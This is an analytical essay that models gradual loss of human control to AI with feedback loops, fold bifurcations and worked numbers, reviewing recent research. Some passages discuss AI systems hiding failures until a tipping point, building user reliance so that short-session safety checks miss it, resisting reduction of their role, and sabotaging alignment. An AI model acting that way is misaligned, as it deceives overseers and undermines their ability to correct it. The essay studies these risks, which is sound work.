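People have influence because states need their labour and taxes, and this influence can reinforce itself. States that need skilled workers and willing soldiers educate people and grant them rights, which makes people more productive and better able to make demands. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence has done more than elections to keep states responsive, and that it helped turn autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. They cite rentier states, which live on oil or other outside income, as evidence of what happens without this dependence. The governments of these states can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay no taxes take less part in politics. Firms similarly depend on people, as workers and as customers who spend their wages.

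How steeply this leverage would fall depends on whether AI can replace workers one by one. If AI systems do 80% of the tasks in a port, but no ship can unload without the other 20%, the remaining workers can still stop the port. Their leverage would stay high through most of the delegation and collapse near the end, which is the kind of steep fall that two stable states require. If each worker is separately replaceable, leverage falls in proportion to delegation, and the loop by itself gives only one stable state. Evidence from rentier states doesn't settle which case applies, because those states differ from others in many ways besides how many workers they need.

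If AI became expensive, employers would need workers again, but governments might not go back to depending on soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues point out that security forces can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government, so even a totalitarian state has to keep them reasonably content. A government that had automated its police would probably keep the machines when other AI work became more expensive. People could then get their jobs back without recovering the power to protest. They might also keep the vote while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them.

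Human control also persists because people correct visible failures. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that every complex system suffers partial losses of control, and that one caused by AI may be recoverable if systems at every relevant level can absorb the failure, reset and rebuild. A bank whose AI approves bad loans can return those decisions to human loan officers if it still employs some. As people delegate more to AI, failures increase and fewer people are able to respond to them.

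A small calculation shows when this produces two stable states. Let people hand over a fraction a of the remaining human work each year. If taking work back requires a failure in delegated work and a person who can still do that work, it might proceed at the rate b·x(1 − x). Then

dx/dt = (1 − x)(a − bx)

and for a smaller than b the only stable state is x = a/b, even though reclaiming weakens once x passes one half. But if it takes one person to notice the failure and another to do the work, the rate is b·x(1 − x)², and

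dx/dt = (1 − x)(a − bx(1 − x))

With a = 0.16b, the delegation share settles at 20% if it starts below 80% and rises to 100% if it starts above that. The key factor is therefore the number of separate human abilities a correction needs, because delegation weakens each of them.

### What would hold AI control in place

**Loss of skill.** Delegating a task to AI erodes the skill people would need to take it back, so they leave it with the AI. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, and *The enrichment paradox* (2026) model this loop mathematically. The loss could plausibly grow faster than in proportion to delegation, because skilled people train their successors. A hospital that has kept half its radiologists can train more, but one that has kept none has to hire from elsewhere, which fails if every hospital has done the same. The loss also persists after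 delegation is reversed, as with the insurer whose experienced staff had retired. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) separates what a person can do from how much work they hand over, and finds that preserving a skill is worth more when it is harder to reacquire.

**Dependence of infrastructure.** Once suppliers, customers and regulators all exchange documents through AI systems, a firm that works without AI has to maintain a second set of processes to deal with them. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same network effect in culture, where people who avoid AI find it harder to take part as more of the conversation runs through it. The pressure on each holdout may grow only in proportion to the number of users, but the decision to switch is all or nothing, so many holdouts can switch at about the same point. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses railways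 to illustrate how long such choices last. The United States had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and the Union victory helped make one of them the standard. It remained in use after the war because every railway that used it gave the others a reason to keep it.

**Competition.** Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to companies that give it up. This alone does not produce two stable states. If dropping oversight saves money whatever competitors do, every company drops it, and human control is not stable at any level of delegation.

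A second stable state appears if dropping oversight is costly while most firms still have it. Suppose that checking the AI's work costs a firm 10 cents per unit, and that a firm that stops checking while all others continue loses customers and pays fines worth 15 cents per unit. This penalty is proportional to the share of firms still checking. If fewer than a third have stopped, the penalty exceeds 10 cents and firms go back to checking. If more than a third have stopped, checking costs more than the penalty, and the rest stop too. Once every firm has stopped, the penalty is zero, so firms would not resume checking even if its cost fell from 10 cents to 1 cent. A law could make them resume by imposing a fine that doesn't depend on what other firms do. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value such a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and that such rules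 work much less well if other countries don't adopt them.

**Influence on politics and culture.** When companies that profit from replacing people use their wealth to loosen the rules, they earn more and can spend more on loosening them further. In culture, AI systems write texts, people publish them, and developers train the next systems on them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Journalists and users wrote about Sydney so much that their accounts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

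*Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) models a feedback loop in which people contribute less original material, the data get worse, and the models trained on them become less diverse. With moderate dependence on AI and enough outside correction, the system settles at an acceptable level. With more dependence and too little correction, it moves to a stable state of low diversity. These outcomes occur under different conditions, so they show a threshold in the driver but not, by themselves, two stable states under the same conditions. The loop would partly persist if the conditions were reversed, because texts already produced would stay in the archives, although developers could filter them out.

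**Trust that grows with use.** Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models one person and an AI that can only give advice. His state variable ε is the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round it changes according to

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how much the AI's messages build reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. Oberman's example is a driver who asks for directions, finds them usually right, stops checking, and after a year can't reconstruct the route alone. Provided the advice can recommend anything the person might do anyway, he proves that a higher ε never increases what people can guarantee themselves by their own choices, and in general lowers it.

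If η is constant, reliance ε has a single equilibrium at η/(η + δ), which is 91% when η = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. Starting from zero, reliance gets halfway there in about 63 rounds, but if the AI stops building reliance, reliance takes about 693 rounds to halve. It does return to zero, so this slow recovery isn't a second stable state, though an observer could easily mistake it for one. Because of the factor (1 − ε), each message adds less the more the person already relies on the AI, and this levelling-off shape can't produce two states.

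A cleverer advisor doesn't change this. Oberman lets the AI choose in each round between the most helpful answer and a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance, and rewards it with the user's approval, which rises with reliance. An AI that gives little weight to future rounds always chooses the most helpful answer. In his worked example without fading, the AI starts building reliance once each round counts for about 91% as much as the one before. At 95%, under his formula, it stops once ε reaches about 47%, and at 99% once ε reaches about 90%. So the level at which it stops rises continuously from zero as the weight on future rounds passes the threshold, much like the vegetation in Noy-Meir's pasture. Reliance that never fades stays where it is when the AI stops building it, but it would stay at any other level too, so the landscape is flat, with no valleys.

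Oberman calls his equation a deliberate caricature, and he leaves out the loss of skill. If people who rely on advice forget how to manage without it, δ falls as ε rises. Trust and loss of skill together might then produce a second stable state, which trust alone does not.

### Losses that reinforce one another

Most of these loops look too weak or have the wrong shape to hold a regime in place alone. Kulveit and colleagues' case rests largely on the loops acting in combination. They answer the objection that the economy, culture and the state keep one another in check by arguing that influence between them works for harmful ends as well as good ones. The tobacco industry used its wealth for decades to shape both laws and attitudes. They also argue that using one system to repair another can weaken the repairer. If AI takes over paid work and the state supports people with taxes on AI profits,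 citizens lose their economic leverage over the state, and the state gains leverage over them. The incentives to replace people also apply in all three systems at once, so nobody can count on one of them to stay healthy while the others decline.

Whether a loss of human influence keeps growing can depend on how many systems are linked. Suppose that each point of human influence lost in one system causes a loss of c points in each of the others. With two systems, the losses level off if c is below 1. At c = 0.6, for example, an initial loss of one point grows to about 1.6 points in the system where it began. With three systems, each one receives losses from two others, so the losses level off only if c is below 0.5. At c = 0.6, losses would therefore level off if any two of the economy, culture and the state were linked, but would keep growing if all three were.

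The same arithmetic amplifies gains. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his notes on the paper, Tom Davidson asks why the three systems wouldn't reinforce one another to stay good, given that they start out good. A commenter on his post agrees that culture and the economy are tightly coupled but sees no reason to think the coupling favours people. In the two-state picture, both could be right, because the coupling would help maintain human control while it lasted and help prevent its return once it was lost. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate the coupling's strength or give an equation with a fold, and they list the "key thresholds or tipping points" among the open research questions. Their claim that the loss would be effectively irreversible is therefore a judgement about feedback loops whose strength nobody has measured.

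Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues for the related *accumulative hypothesis*, that many lesser harms from AI would gradually wear down society's resilience until a shock triggered an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2035, fake videos, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and unstable financial markets have eroded trust in institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents then causes blackouts, the markets crash, riots break out, and governments too busy with their own crises to cooperate drift into wars.

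Kasirzadeh's hypothesis fits the lake model well, with a shrinking basin followed by a shock. But it ends in a collapsed civilisation, which is different from the AI-control regime. She raises the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That explains why a collapse would spread further, but not why people couldn't rebuild. Preventing recovery would take a feedback that holds the collapsed state in place, and the hypothesis doesn't identify one. She gives no equation, and calls for simulations to study how the feedback loops interact.

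### Time to respond, and resistance

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is less urgent than a sudden takeover because people would see it happening. They would understand the problem better as it developed, could use powerful AI to help solve it, and would all have a strong reason to act if everyone were losing out.

This works best for losses that cause visible failures before the threshold, such as a bank's bad loans, which show up in its accounts. Lost skill and growing trust cause few failures while the AI works well, and they weaken the abilities a response would need. Having time also helps less if delay increases the size of the response needed, as it does once the system has crossed a fold. The disagreement is therefore about whether the harm becomes obvious before a modest response stops working, and neither Davidson nor Kulveit et al. offer data on this.

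Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedbacks that make things worse and leave out how society would react to its own decline. He points to the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, to the film and television writers who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and to *reactance*, the urge to restore a freedom people feel they are losing. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently. That is a serious problem for a model with one delegation share for the whole world. Some countries might keep human control while others lost it, unless competition between them pushed them all the same way.

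Resistance is still consistent with the two-state model, because it helps keep human control stable. Without it, a scenario would have only the pull towards AI control. The model requires resistance to be strong at low levels of delegation and weak at high ones. Jedlička's own material suggests how it might weaken. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs depend on AI companies and who would defend the new order, and he notes that a failed uprising can strengthen the status quo for decades. The Luddites' direct impact was short-lived. Jedlička also warns against *survivorship bias*, the mistake of concluding from past recoveries that the next one is assured, since no society has yet faced machines more intelligent than its members.

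### Control by a few people

Davidson's main objection concerns the end state. Even if wages disappear, he argues, people will still own the capital that earns the income, and they can tax whatever AI systems earn. Most people own little, so wealth and power would become concentrated, but a few people would still hold them. He finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would lose control unless their AI systems were misaligned, pursuing aims other than those people intend. These leaders are few, and truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them coordinate. He guesses that disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

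Under the definition used here, rule by a few people still counts as human control. But the delegation share can't be used to tell it apart from AI control, because the few rulers would also delegate almost everything. The model would need a second variable for how many people can overrule the machines, and it could then have a third stable state in which only a few dozen people can.

Commenters on Davidson's post question whether that state would be stable. One compares the leaders to the British king, in whose name the government still collects taxes although he has little say in how it spends them. AI systems serving an institution might likewise leave its nominal head in place and ignore him. Another commenter objects that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew this. A further reply suggests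 that leaders might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI systems take over afterwards. Each leader who did so would put pressure on the others, because those who controlled AI more tightly would fall behind.

Control by a few is a stage on the way to AI control if the replies are right, but a stable regime of its own if Davidson is right. That regime would probably be hard to leave, because the feedbacks that make states depend on their citizens would be gone and the few would have strong reasons to stay in power.

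### An AI that changes the feedbacks

An AI system with goals of its own might change the coefficients that a fixed equation takes as given, by choosing how visible its failures are, how much its users trust it and how expensive it is to replace. Algae have no such choice about how fast a lake recycles phosphorus. In the example with a = 0.16b, such a system could hide its mistakes until the delegation share had passed 80%. Kasirzadeh uses this point to distinguish her hypothesis from the usual picture of a sudden takeover. In that picture, a superintelligent AI starts and controls the feedback loops, and the forces that might restore balance are absent or powerless. Jedlička acknowledges in a footnote that an advanced AI could itself trigger social upheavals or steer societies towards them.

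Oberman's worked example shows the problem on a small scale. The AI's memory of the relationship is wiped after a fixed number of rounds. If sessions last 15 rounds, the best policy for the AI never builds reliance, and if they last 16, it does. A researcher who measured η in short sessions would find zero and wrongly predict that long relationships are safe. Oberman proves more generally that no safety check made once at deployment can limit the loss if it ignores how long the relationship will last. A cap on reliance that the AI can't influence limits future loss but doesn't undo what the AI has already steered people into.

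His method also suggests a partial answer to the objection. If a modeller knows what the AI is trying to achieve, its best policy can replace the fixed coefficient, and the resulting equation still has ordinary equilibria. But the AI's goal is hard to know. Coefficients estimated from today's systems reflect their behaviour under today's incentives. If the AI resisted attempts to reduce its role, a return fold calculated from those coefficients could make human control look much easier to recover than it is.

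Davidson suggests that alignment may itself have two stable states. AI systems that are aligned enough would help make their successors more aligned, while systems below that level would make little progress on alignment or sabotage the work. The moderate misalignment on which gradual disempowerment most depends would then be unstable, and unlikely to last for the years the process needs. One reply on the same page is that companies might know how to build well-aligned systems and still not use them, because competitors with cheaper, less aligned ones would take their customers. In that case, competition would keep alignment at the intermediate level, making that level stable too.

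## A minimal model with a fold, worked with numbers

Feedbacks such as lost skill, shared infrastructure and competition can create two stable states only if they are strong enough. A simple equation can show how strong they must be.

A limited search found no published model that has a fold and control over society as its state variable, although one may exist. The closest is in Li and Lu's *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026). That model has a fold and a hysteresis band, but its state variable is the gap between the range of behaviour that supervisors can tell apart and the range that a deployed AI system shows. It describes the supervision of one system, and Li and Lu have not tested it on a real one. The model in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) also has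 a fold, but its state variables are two kinds of human intelligence.

Two other models come closer to the right variable. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to track *decisive coalitions*, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. They measure the size of the smallest such groups and how many of their members are human. Erosion ends when a single minimal coalition decides everything. A fold would also require an outside condition with a threshold at which human control can no longer sustain itself. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* follows the share of AI-development work that resists oversight, and failure in that model is generally smooth, with no single moment of handover. Han and colleagues still list how delegation between humans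 and machines evolves as one of the questions researchers should model.

The model below is therefore an illustration made for this text and not a finding. Its numbers describe no real society.

### The equation

Let x be the share of consequential decisions that AI makes without an effective human check. This is the delegation share, restricted to decisions that matter and that people could not in practice overturn. The model is

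dx/dt = (1 − x)(a + r·x²) − b·x

The first part is the rate at which people hand decisions over, and the second is the rate at which they take them back.

The factor 1 − x is the share of decisions that people still control. Only these can be handed over, so handovers slow down as fewer are left.

The slow driver a is the external pressure to delegate, for example from cheaper AI or looser liability rules. If a is 0.1, people hand over 10% of their remaining decisions per unit of time, even if nobody has delegated anything before.

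The term r·x² adds the handovers that earlier delegation causes, and r sets its strength. The term quadruples when x doubles. A square is a natural choice if a handover requires two conditions at once. Suppose a hospital gives up its own purchasing staff only when its supplier insists on dealing with AI buyers and no experienced buyer is left to hire. If each condition holds independently with probability x, both hold with probability x².

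The reclaim rate b is the fraction of delegated decisions that people take back per unit of time, so a decision stays delegated for 1/b on average. Setting b = 1 makes that average the unit of time. If people take five years on average to reclaim a decision, a time of 3 below means 15 years.

Holding b constant favors human control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not regain lost agency: AI systems in control would have to agree to give it back, people might have lost the skills, and removing AI from many decision processes at once would be costly. All three would make b fall as x rises. He also suggests tracking how often humans override AI recommendations. That figure would help to estimate x more than b, because overriding one recommendation doesn't remove AI from the decision process.

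It also matters which decisions count towards x. Boudreaux describes "agenda control", in which AI casts no vote but decides which options people see. If an AI system narrows a minister's list to three options and she has no way of finding out what it left off, her decision belongs in x, even though she formally made it and chose freely among the three.

The equation itself keeps x between 0 and 1. At x = 0 there is nothing to take back, so the rate of change is a, which is zero or positive. At x = 1 there is nothing left to hand over, so the rate is −b and x falls.

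Dividing the equation by b shows that its equilibria depend only on the ratios a/b and r/b. When nearly everything is delegated, x² is close to 1, and earlier delegation alone causes people to hand over each remaining decision about r/b times as fast as they take back each delegated one.

### The equilibrium curve and its folds

Setting dx/dt to zero and solving for a gives the pressure that would hold the system at any chosen x:

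a = b·x/(1 − x) − r·x²

The first term is the pressure that would be needed without self-reinforcement. It grows without limit as x approaches 1, because fewer and fewer human decisions remain that can be delegated to replace those that people reclaim. The second term is the part of that pressure that comes from earlier delegation.

If the curve always rises with x, each value of a has one equilibrium. If it rises, falls and rises again, some values of a have three. The turning points are the folds, and they lie where the slope of the curve is zero:

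b/(1 − x)² − 2r·x = 0, or 2r·x(1 − x)² = b

Whether this has a solution depends on how large x(1 − x)² can become. It is zero at x = 0 and at x = 1, and its maximum is at x = 1/3, where it equals 1/3 × 4/9 = 4/27. The left-hand side can therefore reach b only if 8r/27 is at least b. Folds exist only if

r/b > 27/8 = 3.375

At 27/8, the two folds coincide at x = 1/3 and a = b/8. Mathematicians call such a point a *cusp*, a term that *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) also uses in its review of tipping points.

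The American Mathematical Society's *The Catastrophe Machine* (2000) gives the textbook case of a cusp, in which the region with two stable states widens as the 3/2 power of the distance from the cusp. The same happens in this model. Just past the threshold, the folds are about 0.19b·(r/b − 3.375)^1.5 apart. With b = 1 and r = 3.45, they lie at a = 0.118 and a = 0.115. Hysteresis that narrow would be nearly impossible to see in real data, so a society slightly above the threshold would look much like one slightly below it.

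The second threshold concerns the way back. The AI-controlled state survives without outside pressure if the equation has an equilibrium above x = 0 when a = 0. Setting a to zero in the curve and dividing by x gives

r·x(1 − x) = b

The product x(1 − x) has a maximum of 1/4, at x = 1/2, so such an equilibrium exists only if r/b is at least 4. At x = 1/2, earlier delegation leads people to hand over each human decision at the rate r/4, and they take back each delegated decision at the rate b. There are as many human decisions as delegated ones at that point, so the flows balance when r/4 = b.

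If r/b lies between 3.375 and 4, the return fold is at a positive a, so lowering a far enough restores human control and closes the loop. Above 4, the return fold would be at a negative a, which makes no sense in this model because it would push x below zero when nothing is delegated. The AI-controlled state therefore persists even when a is 0.

The loop closes only in a narrow range of r/b. Raising r/b by 19%, from 3.375 to 4, takes the model from no hysteresis to a loop that can't close. With r = 3 and b = 1 there is no fold, but if b fell below 0.89, two folds would appear, and if it fell below 0.75, no reduction of a would restore the first state. So in this model, a shift that people could undo by reversing the outside pressure is a special case between a smooth response and a lasting shift.

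### Three cases

All three cases have b = 1. The next table lists the equilibria for five values of a, with unstable thresholds in brackets.

| Pressure a | r = 3 | r = 3.6 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, (0.28), 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07, (0.20), 0.73 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17, (0.33), 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

When three equilibria exist, they add up to 1. The equilibrium condition expands to r·x³ − r·x² + (a + b)x − a = 0, and the roots of a cubic add up to minus the coefficient of x² divided by the coefficient of x³, which here is r/r = 1. This gives a quick check of the table. It also gives the size of each jump, because at a fold two of the three equilibria are equal and the system lands at the third.

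**r = 3.** This is below 27/8, so x responds smoothly to a, though unevenly. As a rises from 0.10 to 0.20, x rises from 0.13 to 0.43, and around x = 0.31 it is about four times as sensitive to a as it is near x = 0. Somebody who saw only those years could easily believe that society had tipped. But if a went back to 0.10, x would return to 0.13 along the same path.

Around x = 0.31 the return time is 6 units, compared with 1 unit when a and x are both zero. A system can therefore recover more and more slowly as a rises without being near a fold.

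With r = 3.6 and a = 0.10, the equilibria are exactly x = 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. At x = 1/3, for example, people hand decisions over at the rate 2/3 × (0.1 + 3.6/9) = 1/3 and take them back at the same rate. Below this value, at x = 0.25, the rate of change is −0.006, so x falls towards 1/6. Above it, at x = 0.40, the rate of change is +0.006, so x rises towards 1/2.

If a rises slowly from zero, x reaches 0.24 at a = 0.108. Any further increase removes the lower equilibrium, and x climbs to 0.52. Lowering a back to 0.10 leaves x at 0.50, compared with 0.17 on the way up. The system returns to the lower equilibrium only when a falls below 0.089, where x drops from 0.43 to 0.13. That is just 18% below the level at which the system tipped, whereas in the lake with b = 0.52 the load had to fall by almost three quarters.

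The pulls towards the two states are weak. If the time unit is a year, rates of ±0.006 move x by about 0.6 percentage points a year. Ordinary political events, such as a scandal or a change of government, could easily move x by more than that. A society with these parameters might drift between the two states for reasons that have little to do with a, and describing it in terms of two separate regimes would then be of little use.

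With **r = 5**, which is above 4, the outward fold comes earlier, at a = 0.065, when x is only 0.13, and x then rises to 0.73. Lowering a back to 0 only brings x down to 0.72, because the return fold is at a = −0.30, which a cannot reach.

At a = 0, human control (x = 0) is also stable. The threshold between the two states is at x = 0.28, so x returns to zero only if something other than a lower a pushes it from 0.72 to below 0.28. People would have to take back more than 60% of the delegated decisions within a short time. If they took back half and then stopped, x would fall to 0.36 and then climb back to 0.72.

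In this model, society can lose human control by the same two routes as the lake. If the parameter a rises slowly past 0.065, the result is what *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* calls *bifurcation-induced* tipping. If a shock causes the change, the paper calls it *noise-induced* tipping. For example, with a held at 0.05, x rests at 0.07 and the threshold is at 0.20, so a war or financial crisis that led people to hand over another 14% of consequential decisions at once would be enough to cause tipping.

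Crossing the fold by a small margin has little visible effect at first. Suppose a rises from 0.065 to 0.07 and stays there, with x at 0.13. Integrating the equation shows that x takes about 15 units of time to reach 0.5, and about 10 of those to reach 0.20. If people usually take a year to reclaim a decision, the share rises by less than one percentage point a year on average for the first decade, even though the human-controlled equilibrium no longer exists. Near the fold, handovers and reclaims almost cancel, so x changes slowly.

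### What the upper state looks like

The stable state with high x is not complete AI control, and it may not be AI control in any ordinary sense. At r = 3.6 and a = 0.10, people would still effectively check half of all consequential decisions in that state, and few people would call that an AI-control regime.

The condition r·x(1 − x) = b gives the reinforcement needed to sustain a given level of x without outside pressure. For AI to hold 90% of consequential decisions at a = 0, r/b has to be 1/(0.9 × 0.1), or about 11. At that strength, the outward fold is at a = 0.025, and society tips when x is only 0.05. Stronger reinforcement raises the upper state and lowers the delegation share just before the jump, from 0.24 at r = 3.6 to 0.13 at r = 5 and about 0.05 at r = 11. The most severe shifts in this model therefore begin while delegation is still low, so the level of x is a poor measure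 of danger.

Even the level of x may be the wrong measure. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) uses a maximum instead of a share. It counts the effective centre of control as AI-mediated if the part of the system with the greatest capacity to change things is an AI with authority over a domain relevant to sovereignty, even if humans keep their roles. One AI system running a country's power grid and payment system could meet that condition with x at 0.1. The fold model would then place the society safely in its lower state, although the paper's criterion had already been met.

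### Replacing the squared term

The results above depend on how the reinforcement changes with x. Suppose that it grows in proportion to delegation, so that each additional delegated decision adds the same amount:

dx/dt = (1 − x)(a + r·x) − b·x

Setting this to zero gives the quadratic equation

r·x² − (r − a − b)x − a = 0

The product of its two solutions is −a/r, which is negative for any a above zero, so one solution is positive and the other negative. Since dx/dt is positive at x = 0 and negative at x = 1, the positive solution lies between 0 and 1 and is stable. With a linear term and a above zero, the model therefore has exactly one stable state, however large r is.

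When a = 0 and r is greater than b, the model has two equilibria, x = 0 and x = 1 − b/r. Only the second is stable. As r rises past b, the model goes through a transcritical bifurcation like the one in Noy-Meir's pasture. With b = 1, the stable share is 0 at r = 1, 0.2 at r = 1.25 and 0.5 at r = 2, and it returns through the same values if r falls.

The linear model can nevertheless look irreversible. With r = 5 and b = 1, lowering a to zero leaves x at 0.8, even higher than in the squared model. An observer who saw that removing the outside pressure had not restored human control might wrongly conclude that there were two stable states. The models respond differently if people make one large effort to take decisions back, bringing x down to 0.05, and then stop. In the squared model with a = 0, x continues to fall to zero. In the linear model it climbs back to 0.4 within about 0.7 units of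 time, because any remaining delegation is enough to start the growth again, and only a lasting change in r or b would keep it down. A single campaign to reclaim decisions therefore has a lasting effect only if reinforcement is squared and the campaign is large enough.

The exponent can differ from 2. The next table gives the two thresholds for three values of p when xᵖ replaces x², along with the value of x at which folds first appear.

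| Exponent p | Folds exist above r/b = | Loop fails to close above r/b = | Folds first appear at x = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.33 | 2.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 3.375 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 5.33 | 6.75 | 0.50 |

Any exponent p above 1 gives two stable states if r/b is large enough. The thresholds 27/8 and 4 apply only to p = 2, as does the rule that society tips before AI holds a third of consequential decisions. With p = 3, the jump can start at any AI share below one half. The range of r/b in which the loop closes is narrow in all three rows, at 12%, 19% and 27% of the lower threshold.

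Choosing between these versions requires evidence about curvature, meaning whether the tenth firm in an industry to delegate its decisions puts more pressure on the others than the first did, and the fiftieth more than the tenth. Data showing only that delegation spreads from firm to firm fit the linear model just as well. The two versions are also hard to tell apart when delegation is low, because the squared term is tiny then and a small error in estimating the parameter a would hide it.

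The reclaim term matters as much as the reinforcement. If taking a decision back needs someone who can still make it, people reclaim decisions at the rate b·x(1 − x), as in the earlier example, and the equation turns into

dx/dt = (1 − x)(a + r·x² − b·x)

In this version, two stable states require r/b > 1/2 instead of r/b > 27/8, and the AI-controlled state remains stable at a = 0 when r/b > 1 instead of r/b > 4. That state is now x = 1, where no consequential decision has a human check. With b = 1, r = 0.8 and a = 0.25, x stays at 0.35 unless something pushes it above 0.90, and then it goes to 1. At these values of b and r, x = 1 becomes unstable when a falls below 0.2, which closes the hysteresis loop. The original equation with r = 0.8 has only one stable state for every value of a.

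## Published models that contain a fold

Published models have folds in people's ability to adapt, the knowledge a community shares, human intelligence, and the growth of AI capability. None of these variables is effective human control, but people would need the first three to take decisions back from AI. A fold in any of those three could therefore make the reclaim rate drop abruptly. Few of the parameters in these models come from data.

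### Adaptive capacity

*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models the ability of a worker, firm or research team to cope when familiar routines stop working. People build this capacity by exploring, which means diagnosing problems themselves, trying alternatives and revising. When an AI system supplies the answer, they don't need to explore. Their output rises, but their ability to handle unfamiliar problems declines unnoticed because familiar tasks still go well.

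The state variable z is the stock of adaptive capacity, from 0 to 1. The driver a is the intensity of AI use, also from 0 to 1. The model has two equations:

s = s₀ − αa

dz/dt = η·s·z^γ·(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)·z

s is the amount of exploration, s₀ is its level without AI, and α is how much exploration each unit of AI use displaces. In the second equation, exploration rebuilds capacity at a rate set by η, and capacity that people don't exercise decays at a rate set by ρ. The exponent γ determines how much existing capacity helps build more.

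With γ = 2, one equilibrium is z = 0. Dividing the rest of the equation by z shows that any other equilibrium must satisfy

z(1 − z) = ρ(1 − s)/(ηs)

The left side has a maximum of 1/4, at z = 1/2. The right side grows as exploration falls. While the right side is below 1/4, the equation has two solutions, an unstable threshold and a stable high state. They meet when the right side equals 1/4, at s = 4ρ/(η + 4ρ).

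Battu uses η = 4, ρ = 1, s₀ = 0.85 and α = 0.6. These values put the fold at s = 0.5, where a = (0.85 − 0.5)/0.6 ≈ 0.583.

| AI use a | Exploration s | Unstable threshold | High state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.046 | 0.954 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | – | – |

Capacity in the high state falls from 0.954 to 0.5 as the fold approaches, so the warning would be more visible than in the lake. At a = 0.6, the only remaining state is z = 0.

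Battu's equation for γ = 2 is the minimal model of delegation with the outside pressure set to zero, r replaced by ηs, and b replaced by ρ(1 − s). The variable z is a human ability, whereas x in the minimal model was the share of decisions made by AI. In the minimal model, AI control could sustain itself without outside pressure if r/b was at least 4. Human capacity in Battu's model survives only if the corresponding ratio, ηs/(ρ(1 − s)), is at least 4. This ratio is about 23 without AI and falls to 4 at the fold.

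The loop doesn't close because the state z = 0 is stable for every s below 1, including the 0.85 that people manage without any AI. When z is small, z² is much smaller than z, so decay outpaces rebuilding unless s is exactly 1. Withdrawing AI restores the high state only if z is still above 0.046. Below that, capacity keeps declining to zero even without AI.

This result depends on all new capacity growing out of existing capacity. If schools teach a few people to explore from scratch, the equation gains a term m(1 − z). At a = 0, the low state then disappears once m exceeds about 0.0017, roughly 1% of the rate at which capacity decays. The hysteresis loop closes, but only at very low AI use. With m = 0.002, recovery takes roughly a hundred units of time, whereas capacity that nobody exercises shrinks to about a third in one unit. The small added term therefore turns an irreversible loss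 into an extremely slow recovery, and the two would be hard to tell apart in practice.

The model has a fold only if the exponent γ exceeds 1. With γ = 1, rebuilding and decay are both proportional to z when z is small, and the only positive equilibrium is z = 1 − ρ(1 − s)/(ηs). With Battu's other numbers, this equilibrium declines smoothly from 0.956 without AI to 0.25 at full AI use, and rises along the same path if AI use falls again. Without AI, capacity is almost the same with Battu's γ (0.954) as with γ = 1 (0.956), so measuring capacity before AI arrived could not show which version is right. With γ below 1, rebuilding is strongest relative to decay when little capacity is left, and recovery is smooth.

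Battu argues for γ > 1 on the grounds that rebuilding a weak ability needs mentors, working routines and some competence to start from, so an hour of exploration produces more in a team that still has these. This is plausible and resembles the argument that skilled people train their successors. But the location of the fold is sensitive to γ, moving from a = 0.76 for γ = 1.5 to a = 0.37 for γ = 3.

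If AI complements exploration, α is negative and AI use raises s. Battu's examples are systems that ask for the user's diagnosis before giving an answer, or that generate competing hypotheses for the user to judge. With α = −0.1, full AI use raises s from 0.85 to 0.95, the high state rises to 0.987, the threshold falls to 0.013, and no fold occurs. Such a system could restore the capacity of a team that had fallen to 0.03 and would decline to zero without AI. A team at 0.01 would still decline, because the low state remains and 0.01 is below the threshold.

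The sign of α may differ between people who use the same system, because an answer that helps an expert search further may replace the practice a novice needs. Battu also notes that if people with less capacity are more tempted to ask for complete answers, α grows as z falls, which strengthens the collapse.

AI use, a, is a driver in this model because it doesn't depend on z, but people do choose it. Battu argues that they choose too much, because users get the productivity gain while part of the value of their adaptability goes to others. With the benefit function in the paper's appendix, the best level for society is about a = 0.47, but private users would choose a = 1, well past the fold. The gap follows from the example's weights on future capacity, which are 0.58 for society and 0.035 for the private user.

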